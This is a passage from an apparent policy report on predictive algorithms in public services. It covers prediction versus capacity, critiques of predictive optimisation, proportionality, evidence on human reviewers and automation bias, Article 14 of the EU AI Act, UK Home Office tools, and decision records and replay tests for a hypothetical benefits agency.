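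prediction-access ratio = (gain in welfare from slightly more access) ÷ (gain in welfare from slightly better prediction)

Access here means the share of the population that a programme can serve. If the ratio is 3, a small increase in access does three times as much good as a small improvement in prediction, so increasing access is the better use of money unless it costs more than three times as much.

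In Perdomo's simplest model, the benefit of the help follows a bell curve across people. The ratio is then γ/α, where α is the share of people the programme can reach and γ is the square root of the share of variation in benefit that the predictor explains. For a tutoring programme with places for 2% of pupils and a weak predictor that explains 4% of the variation, γ is 0.2, α is 0.02 and the ratio is 10. The scarcer the places, the greater the advantage of adding places over refining the predictor, because nearly everybody on the waiting list would benefit.

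In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) applied the idea to the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They measured a programme by its recall, the share of the people in greatest need that it finds. They trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, then tested it on those who became unemployed in 2015. The model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed out of work, which is typical for predictions about people's lives.

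About 15% of unemployment cases lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Using the model, an office that could screen 10% of jobseekers would have found 28% of these cases, and one that could screen 25% would have found 56%. Both results are more than twice what chance would give. But to find three-quarters of these cases, the office would have had to screen roughly 40% of all jobseekers. With a model of this quality, extra screening capacity usually helped find more of these cases than a comparable improvement in prediction. Better prediction mattered most when the model explained almost nothing or almost everything.

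Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tried a decision tree with four levels of questions, small enough to print on one sheet of paper. It lost only 1–8% of the complex model's value. Caseworkers can explain a simple model like this to claimants, and an office might recover the lost value by screening a few more people. An agency that wants a complex model should therefore have to show what it adds to a simple one.

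Sometimes an AI system may not need to make predictions about individuals. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites research on Wisconsin schools in which warning systems could deliver much of their value without scoring each pupil. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a model in which picking individuals works better than picking whole units, such as schools, only if inequality between the units is low and the budget is high.

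None of this applies directly to fraud. Perdomo limits the results to goods such as tutoring or vaccines, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that a false positive does no harm, but at the benefits agency it does. If 1,000 extra checks find 40 more wrong claims, they also trouble 960 more people whose claims are correct. A better model that found the same 40 within the existing 5,000 checks would trouble 40 fewer people than the agency does now. Where a flag is a burden, better prediction has an advantage that the ratio doesn't include, so the finding that adding capacity usually helps more than improving prediction may well not hold. Choosing whole neighbourhoods also looks worse, as the complaints about SyRI's problem districts suggest. The research applies much better if the agency uses the score to offer people help with their forms.

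### The case against predicting individuals

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) doubt that better models would fix the problems with most systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, collected 47 examples and studied eight consequential ones, including COMPAS, which US courts use to assess defendants before trial, and a tool that helps a Pennsylvania county choose which families to investigate for child maltreatment.

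"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections to basing decisions about people on predictions of what they will do. The first is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to leave college because of a planned move to another city, and extra tutoring won't change that. The second is that the data may not measure what developers want to predict. For example, they want to predict crime but can only count arrests, which also reflect where the police patrol. The third is that a model fitted in one place may fail in another. One pre-trial tool drew on 1.5 million cases, yet courts used it in some places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data.

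Some errors are unavoidable because much of what happens to people is unpredictable. A model that used two pieces of information about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which used 137. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, no technical fix can equalise every kind of error, as Amsterdam found. A fair process also needs explanations and appeals, which reduce the promised savings, and people learn to game whatever the model measures.

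Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence for each of the seven objections in all eight cases, though some of the partial evidence is their own reasoning or comes from similar systems. In the 2023 draft, they conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that anyone who wants one must first answer the objections. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say that the concerns cause the approach to "fail on its own terms".

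This argument only partly applies to the benefits agency. Its model looks for errors that already exist and can be checked against a payslip, whereas nobody can check whether a defendant in custody would have reoffended. The objections about data, unequal errors, appeals and gaming still apply. So does the paper's distinction between opportunities and burdens, under which a system that selects people for investigation needs a stronger justification than one that offers them places on a course.

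The usual reply to criticism of predictive AI is that people are no better. The psychologist Inzlicht makes this argument in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, a response to a book by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. He argues that human judges are also inconsistent and biased, and that their bias is much harder to repair. His best example is a US healthcare algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used past spending as a measure of need. Researchers found the fault and changed the formula, which they could not have done with a doctor's intuition. The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) also provide evidence for using algorithms. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, they calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each one produced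 large benefits and paid for itself. They still call for more development and careful evaluation, and do not recommend expanding these programmes automatically.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) call this reply the "Awful Human Argument" and are sceptical of it for decisions about people, partly because algorithms change the nature of the decision. Inzlicht is surely right that an agency should compare a model with what it does now, not with perfection. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, had their own biases. But unaided judgement is only one of the alternatives to a model. Inzlicht's own example of a good algorithm is a list of criteria with fixed weights, which a committee could add up with pencil and paper. Wang and colleagues are closer to Inzlicht on this point than their titles suggest, since they also favour simple formulas and published rules in some settings and note that a well-designed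 formula can be about as accurate as machine learning.

Wang and colleagues disagree more sharply with Inzlicht about lotteries. They suggest drawing lots among people who meet a minimum standard when the goods are scarce and nobody can predict well who deserves them. Inzlicht objects that this throws away useful information when the stakes are high. A pure lottery would throw away a great deal of information for the benefits agency, but a small one would still be worthwhile because it would provide the random sample the agency needs to estimate the model's misses.

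Researchers could repair the healthcare algorithm because they had the data to examine it, but nobody outside the Dutch government could have done the same for SyRI.

### Less of the same system

An agency doesn't have to choose between the whole system and nothing. Often it can pass the test by using less of it.

An agency can start by checking which data sources the model needs. Suppose the model finds 600 wrong claims when it draws on tax, housing and vehicle records, and 560 when it uses only the agency's own files and payroll data. The agency would then search three more registers, for all 100,000 claimants, to find 40 more wrong claims. A designer can measure this difference by removing one source at a time and running the model again, and the SyRI judgment gives the agency a good reason to do so.

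An organisation can also flag fewer people. On average, it flags about seven correct claimants for each wrong claim, but this ratio varies widely with the score. Suppose the 2,000 highest scores contain 400 of the wrong claims and the next 3,000 contain the other 200. The first group then has four correct claimants for each wrong claim, and the second has 14.

| | Wrong claims found | Correct claimants flagged | Correct claimants per wrong claim |
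|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 2,000 scores | 400 | 1,600 | 4 |
| Next 3,000 scores | 200 | 2,800 | 14 |
| All 5,000 flags | 600 | 4,400 | About 7 |

Someone who accepts the first group may reasonably reject the second. An agency that reports only the average never has to defend the 14.

The agency can use a score to offer advice instead of taking action, so the lower group need not go unchecked. It could write to those 3,000 people, point out the figure that looks odd and ask them to correct it if necessary. In a letter of November 2025, the Dutch government's Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie (2025) argues that risk selection benefits citizens when authorities use it to correct mistakes early or to help people apply, and that it spares people needless fraud checks. It does spare them needless checks compared with the same number of random checks, but not if an agency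 checks far more people than before because the model is cheap.

Before a trial, an agency often can't show that a model works, and the SyRI judgment did not require the state to establish this in advance. The agency can still promise to find out. If permission to use the model lapses after twelve months, the people who want to keep it have to produce the evidence, rather than the people who want to stop it, who usually lack access to the data.

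A stopping rule lets the agency act sooner. Suppose it commits to switching the model off if investigators find fewer than 45 wrong claims among the first 500 flags. At a precision of 12%, they should find about 60. The count would fall below 45 by chance less than 2% of the time if precision were still 12%, but roughly three times in four if it had dropped to 8%. The agency could catch more failing models by raising the limit, but it would also stop more good ones. If it checks the count every week instead of once, it needs a stricter calculation, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

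A rule about precision protects the budget more than it protects claimants. The agency also needs a limit on wrongly stopped payments, which a panel of claimants could set. It can't rely on complaints to count these errors, so someone has to re-examine a sample of the stopped payments.

### Who applies the test

Critics of proportionality have two complaints that reinforce each other. They argue that the test is too flexible, since no law sets how many needless investigations are acceptable to recover an overpayment, and that the first body to apply it is usually the one that wants the system.

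The SyRI case supports both points. The participating bodies decided for themselves whether their data was necessary, and the state persuaded the court that the system was suitable without showing that it had caught anyone. The court allowed the authorities some discretion over what was necessary, as European human rights law does, so at that stage any doubt was resolved in the state's favour. SyRI had a statutory basis from January 2014, but the judgment came only in February 2020, which would be little help to someone flagged in a risk report in the system's second year.

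Even so, the test led the SyRI court to rule against a government that thought its safeguards sufficient. Courts can also examine the earlier steps more closely than that court did. In a 2026 case about exceptions to the UK's two-child limit on benefits, the English Court of Appeal assessed proportionality afresh instead of just reviewing the first judge's assessment, partly because the rules affected a particularly vulnerable group. It still upheld the exceptions, as Solicitors Journal's *R (LMN and EFG) v Work and Pensions Secretary* (2026) reports.

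Some of this elasticity is unavoidable, because how much private distress to accept in order to save public money is a political choice. But an agency has much less room to stretch the test once it has published its figures. "We accept 14 needless investigations for each wrong claim in the lower group" is much easier to dispute than "The model is proportionate", and a claimant, a councillor or a judge can dispute it without understanding the software.

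Who judges whether the use is proportionate matters more. The Hague court objected to the lack of a comprehensive, independent review before the data were linked. There had been only five projects, and the state could not satisfy the court as to why it had not made an impact assessment for each. The benefits agency could still make the case for its model, but have an outside reviewer approve the comparison with clearer forms, the limits for stopping and the end date before the vendor delivers anything.

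## The official who reviews the system's output

Even if an independent body approves the benefits agency's model, the 4,400 wrongly flagged claimants still depend on reviewers to keep their money. Lawmakers and agencies rely heavily on these reviewers. A good deal of evidence now shows that reviewers catch a system's mistakes in some settings, but follow them or add their own in others.

### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

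A reviewer who decides not to follow the system's output overrides it. The software needs a button for this, but the other requirements for overriding are harder to meet.

The model might flag a cleaner because the income on her claim form is lower than the figure in the payroll data. If the screen shows only the score and those two figures, the reviewer can do little more than repeat the model's comparison. A payslip would show that the month had five paydays, which could explain the difference. To change the outcome, the reviewer needs evidence like this from outside the score and the data behind it.

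A careful check of a flagged claim takes 30 minutes, but an agency with 1,500 hours for 5,000 flags can spend only 18 minutes on each. Reviewers must also know the benefit rules and the model's weaknesses well enough to recognise when a claim was flagged only because the month had a fifth payday, and they need the authority to clear the claim themselves.

Reviewers must also be able to disagree with the system without suffering for it later. If a reviewer clears a claim that turns out to be fraudulent, somebody will probably ask why, but a claimant may never find out that a reviewer confirmed a mistaken flag. Confirming is therefore safer for the reviewer, even if no manager has ever said so.

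The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes cases in which working conditions made it harder for officials to review or change a system's output. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded the number of notices, and many staff processed them without a proper review.

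### How well reviewers catch mistakes

Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine. Later researchers named one result of this arrangement automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. In a 2023 study cited by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and even the experienced ones became much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

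In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for a tendency to trust algorithms more than human experts in three Dutch experiments and did not find it. Participants saw a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence, and they followed it about equally often whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They may still have trusted both too much.

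In the second experiment, with 904 participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did find what they call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. They found no such pattern in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, which took place shortly after the Dutch child care benefits scandal. They suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold once that alertness fades.

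The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a larger test with recruiters and lenders, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and then decided how much of an investment's return to give back to a lender. The researchers used the applicants' results to train two kinds of recommendation system. The "generic" kind used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it strongly favoured men. The "fair" kind left out gender and nationality.

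Next, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. They were just as likely to follow the fair system as the generic one, even though the team had told them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because some professionals overrode it in favour of the applicants they preferred.

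The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose did well, which gave them a reason to accept a recommendation based on gender if they thought it was accurate. A salaried official doesn't have that incentive. But in the follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so ordinary employment may create a similar incentive. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers this guidance and data on their own past performance.

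A University of Washington experiment on hiring had a similar result. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first on their own and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Their choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions. Participants in both experiments were unable to seek more information, as a good caseworker would. The Joint Research Centre deliberately gave its professionals the same facts about each applicant that its systems used.

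Reviewers in real offices often have information beyond the system's output, and some use it well. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use the child maltreatment tool that Wang and colleagues studied, which gives each report a risk score. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. They found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners also had the caller's account, which gave them grounds to doubt the score.

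The same screeners also reduced the racial disparity in investigations. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues calculated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points.

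Evidence from the courts is less encouraging. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Kosuke Imai and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly chosen half, roughly, of about 1,900 cases, the judge received scores for the risk that the arrested person would miss court or commit a new crime. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, though there were hints that they led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same trial and found that the scores had not made bail decisions more accurate, but that letting the algorithm decide alone would have made them less accurate.

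Some judges often override an algorithm's recommendations, and do so badly. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and seemed to make more use of relevant information it did not have.

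Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and was concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of the systems were weaker than current ones. Stronger systems may make a reviewer less useful, unless the reviewer can check information that the system doesn't have.

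At the benefits agency, a reviewer who asks for the person's payslip can probably judge cases more accurately than a model that is wrong about 88% of the people it flags, but a reviewer who looks only at the score and the data behind it probably can't.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act already requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used for benefits, hiring, credit and migration. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to July 2026, the provider (the Act's term for the vendor) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (paragraph 1). The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse (paragraph 2), and must match the system's risks, autonomy and context (paragraph 3). The provider can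 build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that 88% of flags are mistaken, and notice if flags suddenly double in one district |
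| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | See the results of tests of the office's own reviewers |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Read a high score as a reason to check, not as a finding of fraud |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output | Assess a claim without the score, clear a flagged claim, or withdraw a flag already sent to investigators |
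| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt new flags after a faulty update and return to the old screening |

Points (d) and (e) give the reviewer real power, but both depend on the deployer. A reviewer can't safely stop the flags if nobody remembers how to screen claims without them.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, the settings where a false match would do many people the most damage.

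Point (b) is the weakest part of Article 14. It requires systems to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic system could lead them to discriminate and followed it anyway. Article 14 also sets no minimum time per case and does not protect a reviewer from a manager who dislikes overrides. Article 26 helps somewhat, because it requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

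The 2025 guidance from the EDPS covers much of what Article 14 leaves open, although it gives practical advice and does not interpret the law. It takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: the overseer needs a means to intervene, access to relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. The guidance mostly makes organisations responsible for meeting these conditions. They should allow enough time for each review and ensure staff do not fear consequences for overriding. Training should include cases where the system failed, because seeing them can reduce automation bias.

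The guidance also says that a deployer whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume that the system is operating autonomously and design its safeguards accordingly. This is a practical precaution and doesn't settle whether the decision is solely automated in law. The benefits agency would still have to plan for the possibility that its reviewers catch hardly any of the 4,400 mistaken flags, instead of assuming they will catch them.

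### Override rates and planted cases

An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers are doing their job will probably start by counting overrides, since the software can log them automatically, but the count is easy to misread. Suppose one office overrides 5% of the flags at random, perhaps because tired staff clear a claim now and then to look attentive. A second office checks properly and overrides 80% of the false positives and 10% of the correct flags. A third overrides at random, but as often as the second, so the count alone can't distinguish between them.

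| Office | Flags overridden | Correct claims cleared | Wrong claims cleared | Correct claims stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 5% | 250 | 220 | 30 | 4,180 |
| Careful | 3,580 | 3,520 | 60 | 880 |
| Random, 72% | 3,580 | About 3,150 | About 430 | About 1,250 |

The careful office and the office that overrides at random both have an override rate of 72%, so a manager who looked only at that rate could not tell them apart. But the random office lets through about 430 of the 600 wrong claims, seven times as many as the careful office, and stops about 370 more correct claims.

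The share of overrides that were right also doesn't help much in judging how carefully an office reviews flags. Because 88% of the flags are mistaken, 88% of random overrides will be right, which is not far below the careful office's 98%.

An agency can learn something from a very low override rate if it also knows how accurate the flags are. An office that overrides only 250 flags must leave at least 4,150 correct claimants without their money, even if all 250 overrides are right. If the agency doesn't know how accurate the flags are, the rate is ambiguous. In Spain, according to an external audit cited by the EDPS, police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have been accepting its output without checking it, or the output may usually have been right.

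Planted test cases can distinguish between these possibilities. In airport baggage screening, software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images and immediately shows the operator whether they caught one. The benefits agency could similarly take closed claims that a full investigation has settled, change the names, and put them in the queue as ordinary flags.

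Suppose ten reviewers each get 20 test claims a year, half correct and half wrong. In the careful office, reviewers should clear about 80 of the 100 correct claims and 10 of the 100 wrong ones, a gap of 70 percentage points. In either of the random offices, the gap should be about zero. The gap shows whether reviewers can tell correct claims from wrong ones, whatever their override rate. With 100 claims of each kind, chance could easily move the 80 up or down by about eight. That is precise enough to judge an office, but ten claims of each kind are too few to judge one person. The tests would take 100 hours, or 4% of the time needed for the real flags.

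The agency can also use test claims to measure automation bias directly. It gives the same claims to two groups of reviewers and shows the flag and score to only one of them. If that group stops payment on 30% of the correct claims and the other group on 10%, the flag and score account for the 20-point difference.

Staff should know that some claims are tests, but not which ones, and the software must intercept each test claim before anyone sends a letter. It is better for the agency to use the results to fix the screen or the workload than to discipline people. If it punished reviewers for every wrong claim they cleared, they would soon learn to stop more payments.

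### What the screen can change

Some of the careful office's advantage could come from the design of its screen. One option is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before they see the score. The EDPS recommends considering this where time allows, and notes that some hospitals encourage radiologists to work this way. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which several designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants disliked the designs that helped most, so an agency that chooses its screen by user satisfaction, as the ISO standard partly encourages, may reject the best one.

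Hiding the score has a limited effect at the benefits agency, because reviewers still know that the model flagged every claim they receive. The agency could make this a little less obvious by mixing in unflagged claims. Adding one for every five flagged claims would mean 1,000 extra checks and 500 more hours. Reviewers would find only about four wrong claims in these checks, but the checks could also serve as the random sample the agency needs anyway.

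A second option is to show reviewers how uncertain the score is. The label "high risk" sounds like an accusation. For the 2,000 claims with the highest scores, a more accurate description is "Of 100 claims with scores like this, about 20 turn out to be wrong." For the next 3,000, the figure is about seven. These numbers give reviewers a reason to look for the innocent explanation first.

Explanations of the score are a less reliable aid. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, also cited by the EDPS, wrong treatment recommendations did the most damage when accompanied by limited but easily understood explanations. Other research has found that simple explanations reduce over-reliance when the task is hard. At the benefits agency, the explanation "reported income differs from payroll data" would help a reviewer who then asks for a payslip, but it could mislead one who treats it as proof.

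The agency also has to decide when reviewers must write down a reason. If only overrides require a reason, overriding takes more effort than agreeing. Requiring a reason for both removes that difference and would take 167 hours for all 5,000 flags, at two minutes each. Reviewers may paste in a stock phrase, but a form that requires them to name the document they compared the figure with is harder to fill in without making the comparison.

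A second reviewer catches mistakes the first one misses, but takes a lot of staff time. Checking only the 1,420 stops that the careful office confirmed would take a colleague 710 hours. A colleague who was equally skilled and made mistakes independently would reduce the wrongly stopped payments from 880 to 176, but would also let 54 more wrong claims through. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people with the same file and the same training tend to make the same mistakes. It helps if the second person doesn't know what the first one decided.

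### The Home Office's tools

A tool used by the UK Home Office, the interior ministry, shows how small design choices can favour agreement with a system's recommendations. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) applies fixed "business rules" to case records and recommends actions for officials to consider, including detention or removal from the country. Caseworkers accept or reject each recommendation. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that IPIC only makes recommendations and that staff have no targets for how many they accept or reject.

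The absence of targets is a point in the tool's favour, as Robodebt shows. But training materials and other documents obtained by campaigners describe a screen that makes it harder to reject a recommendation than to accept it. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. If an explanation takes three minutes, a caseworker who rejects 20 recommendations in a day spends an extra hour explaining them. The time limits also seem the wrong way round, because a mistaken acceptance is more likely than a mistaken rejection to put somebody in detention.

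In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a related tool for reviewing the GPS tags that some migrants must wear. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* calls IPIC's features "design nudges" that discourage proper scrutiny. If the Home Office needs to know why staff depart from the rules so that it can improve them, that is a good reason to ask them to explain rejections, but not to leave acceptances unexplained. The evidence concerns the design and doesn't establish how often caseworkers accept a recommendation they should have rejected.

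The Home Office also uses a tool that makes no recommendation for a reviewer to override. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a large language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The summary can still influence the decision, because the caseworker may never notice a fact that the summary omits.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. In the first, 60 decision-makers had the tool and 15 did not. In the second, 45 had it and 15 did not. The decision-makers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those with the tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less on each transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. A sample of decisions showed similar quality in both groups.

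The pilots could not show whether caseworkers would notice a bad summary, because specialists read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office explored over-reliance only through 11 interviews, in which nobody felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. That is weak evidence, because the interviews were few and people are poor at noticing their own automation bias. According to the evaluation, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six of the 26 survey respondents. A caseworker who doubted a statement could not easily check it, because the designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple.

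The tool went to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. That month the minister, Norris (2026), told Parliament in *Asylum* that it is only an aid and that decision-makers cannot use it to decide a claim. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers do not have to check the output against the original, so the quality of oversight depends on each caseworker. Ministers also say that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that this is hard to reconcile with the claimed saving of 23 minutes, because that time was spent reviewing the transcript. Caseworkers may read faster once they know the outline, but then they read with the summary's version of events already in mind.

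Checks since the rollout are not reassuring. Illingworth reports that specialists had examined 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The other 19 are unexplained. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the tool suspended, puts the checks at 0.3% of all summaries between April and July. The Home Office has not disclosed the total number of summaries, but Illingworth estimates it at about 70,000, which gives a similar share.

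The 22% is not strictly comparable with the pilot's 9%, because the specialists now use a different test. A summary fails if it doesn't help caseworkers orient themselves in the case or if it scores badly for consistency. The specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score for this doesn't make it fail. Omissions are the errors that a caseworker who relies on the summary is least likely to notice. An inbox for reporting bad summaries had received seven reports in four months.

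The Home Office could run a better test using closed cases whose summaries specialists have already rejected. It could give these to caseworkers in the usual format and count how many notice what is wrong. If most do, the minister's defence would be much stronger.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Under Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, a human must make the final decision where the impact is high.

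Green first makes the empirical argument that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and do not reliably tell the two apart. Green then makes the political argument that, by assuming that oversight works, these policies allow governments to adopt faulty or unsuitable systems and point to the human as the safeguard. They also let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff when something goes wrong. On this view, a rule that requires a reviewer can leave claimants worse off than no rule, because without the reviewer the agency might not have been allowed to use the model.

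The best evidence against the first step of the argument is that the Allegheny screeners resisted wrong scores under real working conditions, which is not what we would expect from Green's generalisation. But the screeners had their own information and some freedom to use it, and a policy that merely requires a human in the process does not guarantee either of these.

A different reply is that catching errors is only part of a reviewer's job. *Better together*, an article on fairness and the AI Act, links human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to correcting bias. A claimant can explain a bereavement to an official, who can answer for the decision. This argument has some force, but an official with 18 minutes and a queue has little opportunity for empathy, and it would be unfair to hold that official responsible for a model someone else bought.

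Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, not removing people from these decisions. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. The EDPS comes close to this position when it warns against using human oversight to justify a defective system and asks for oversight based on empirical evidence.

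For the benefits agency, the evidence could come from the mock-up test and the planted claims. If reviewers with 18 minutes per flag clear only half of the correct claims in the test, the agency would have to find the extra 1,000 hours or ask its elected politicians to approve a system that wrongly stops about 2,200 payments.

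## Records that let a decision be reconstructed

The agency can use planted claims to measure how well an office's reviewers perform on average, but not to find out what happened to one claimant. Suppose a reviewer stopped the benefit of the cleaner whom the model flagged because January had a fifth payday. The decision was made on 10 March 2026, and the cleaner appeals on 22 September. By then her employer has corrected an entry in the payroll register and the reviewer has handled hundreds of other flags, so the official who hears her appeal depends on what the agency stored in March.

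Designers therefore have to plan for auditability before the first decision. For each fact, they can ask whether someone could still obtain it in September. The benefit rules that applied in March are public, and the employer should still have the payslips. But the payroll figure as it stood in March, the threshold that week, the words on the reviewer's screen and the reviewer's reason may disappear unless the software saves them at the time.

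### The record of one decision

A decision record holds the inputs, system version, output, human action and reasons for a single decision. The cleaner's might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Why it is hard to recover later |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | Income of €720 (claim form, 3 March); income of €900 (payroll register, copied 9 March); all the model's other inputs | The register keeps only the latest figure |
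| Model and threshold | Version 4.2, with a hash of its file; threshold 68 | The vendor replaces the file, and a manager can change the threshold |
| Output | Score 71, flagged | A later version may score her differently |
| What the reviewer saw | The score, both income figures and the line "reported income differs from payroll data"; no payslip | The vendor redesigns the screen |
| Action and time | Reviewer 17 opened the claim at 10:42 on 10 March and stopped payment at 10:49 | Nobody remembers |
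| Reason | "Income under-declared by €180", after comparing the form with the payroll register | People tend to tidy up their reasons afterwards |
| Effect | Letter sent 11 March; €250 a week withheld from 16 March | The letter and payment systems keep separate files |
| Later corrections | 6 October: payslips show five paydays of €180 in January; agency owes 30 payments, or €7,500 | Overwriting the old entries would destroy the evidence of the mistake |

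A version number is not enough to identify the model, because a vendor can change a file without changing its number. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash.

The official can see from this record that the reviewer took seven minutes and consulted nothing new, and that the stated reason only repeats the model's comparison. If the agency had stored just the inputs, version and output, the official would find a system that had worked as designed. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on logging work shared between people and AI, argues that such logs are not enough for high-risk uses. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which a log of the software alone doesn't capture.

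### The replay test

To check that a record is complete, the agency can run the stored version of the model on the stored inputs and compare the result with the stored output. If version 4.2 gives the cleaner 71 again, the record is good enough to reproduce her score. A match doesn't show that the score was right, since the model would reproduce a mistake just as reliably. It also gives no information about the reviewer.

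If the replay gives 64 instead, she should apparently never have been flagged. There are several possible explanations, and most of them are innocent.

| Possible cause of the mismatch | How to check |
|---|---|
| The vendor installed an update earlier than the log indicates | Run the neighbouring versions; if 4.3 gives 71, it probably produced her score |
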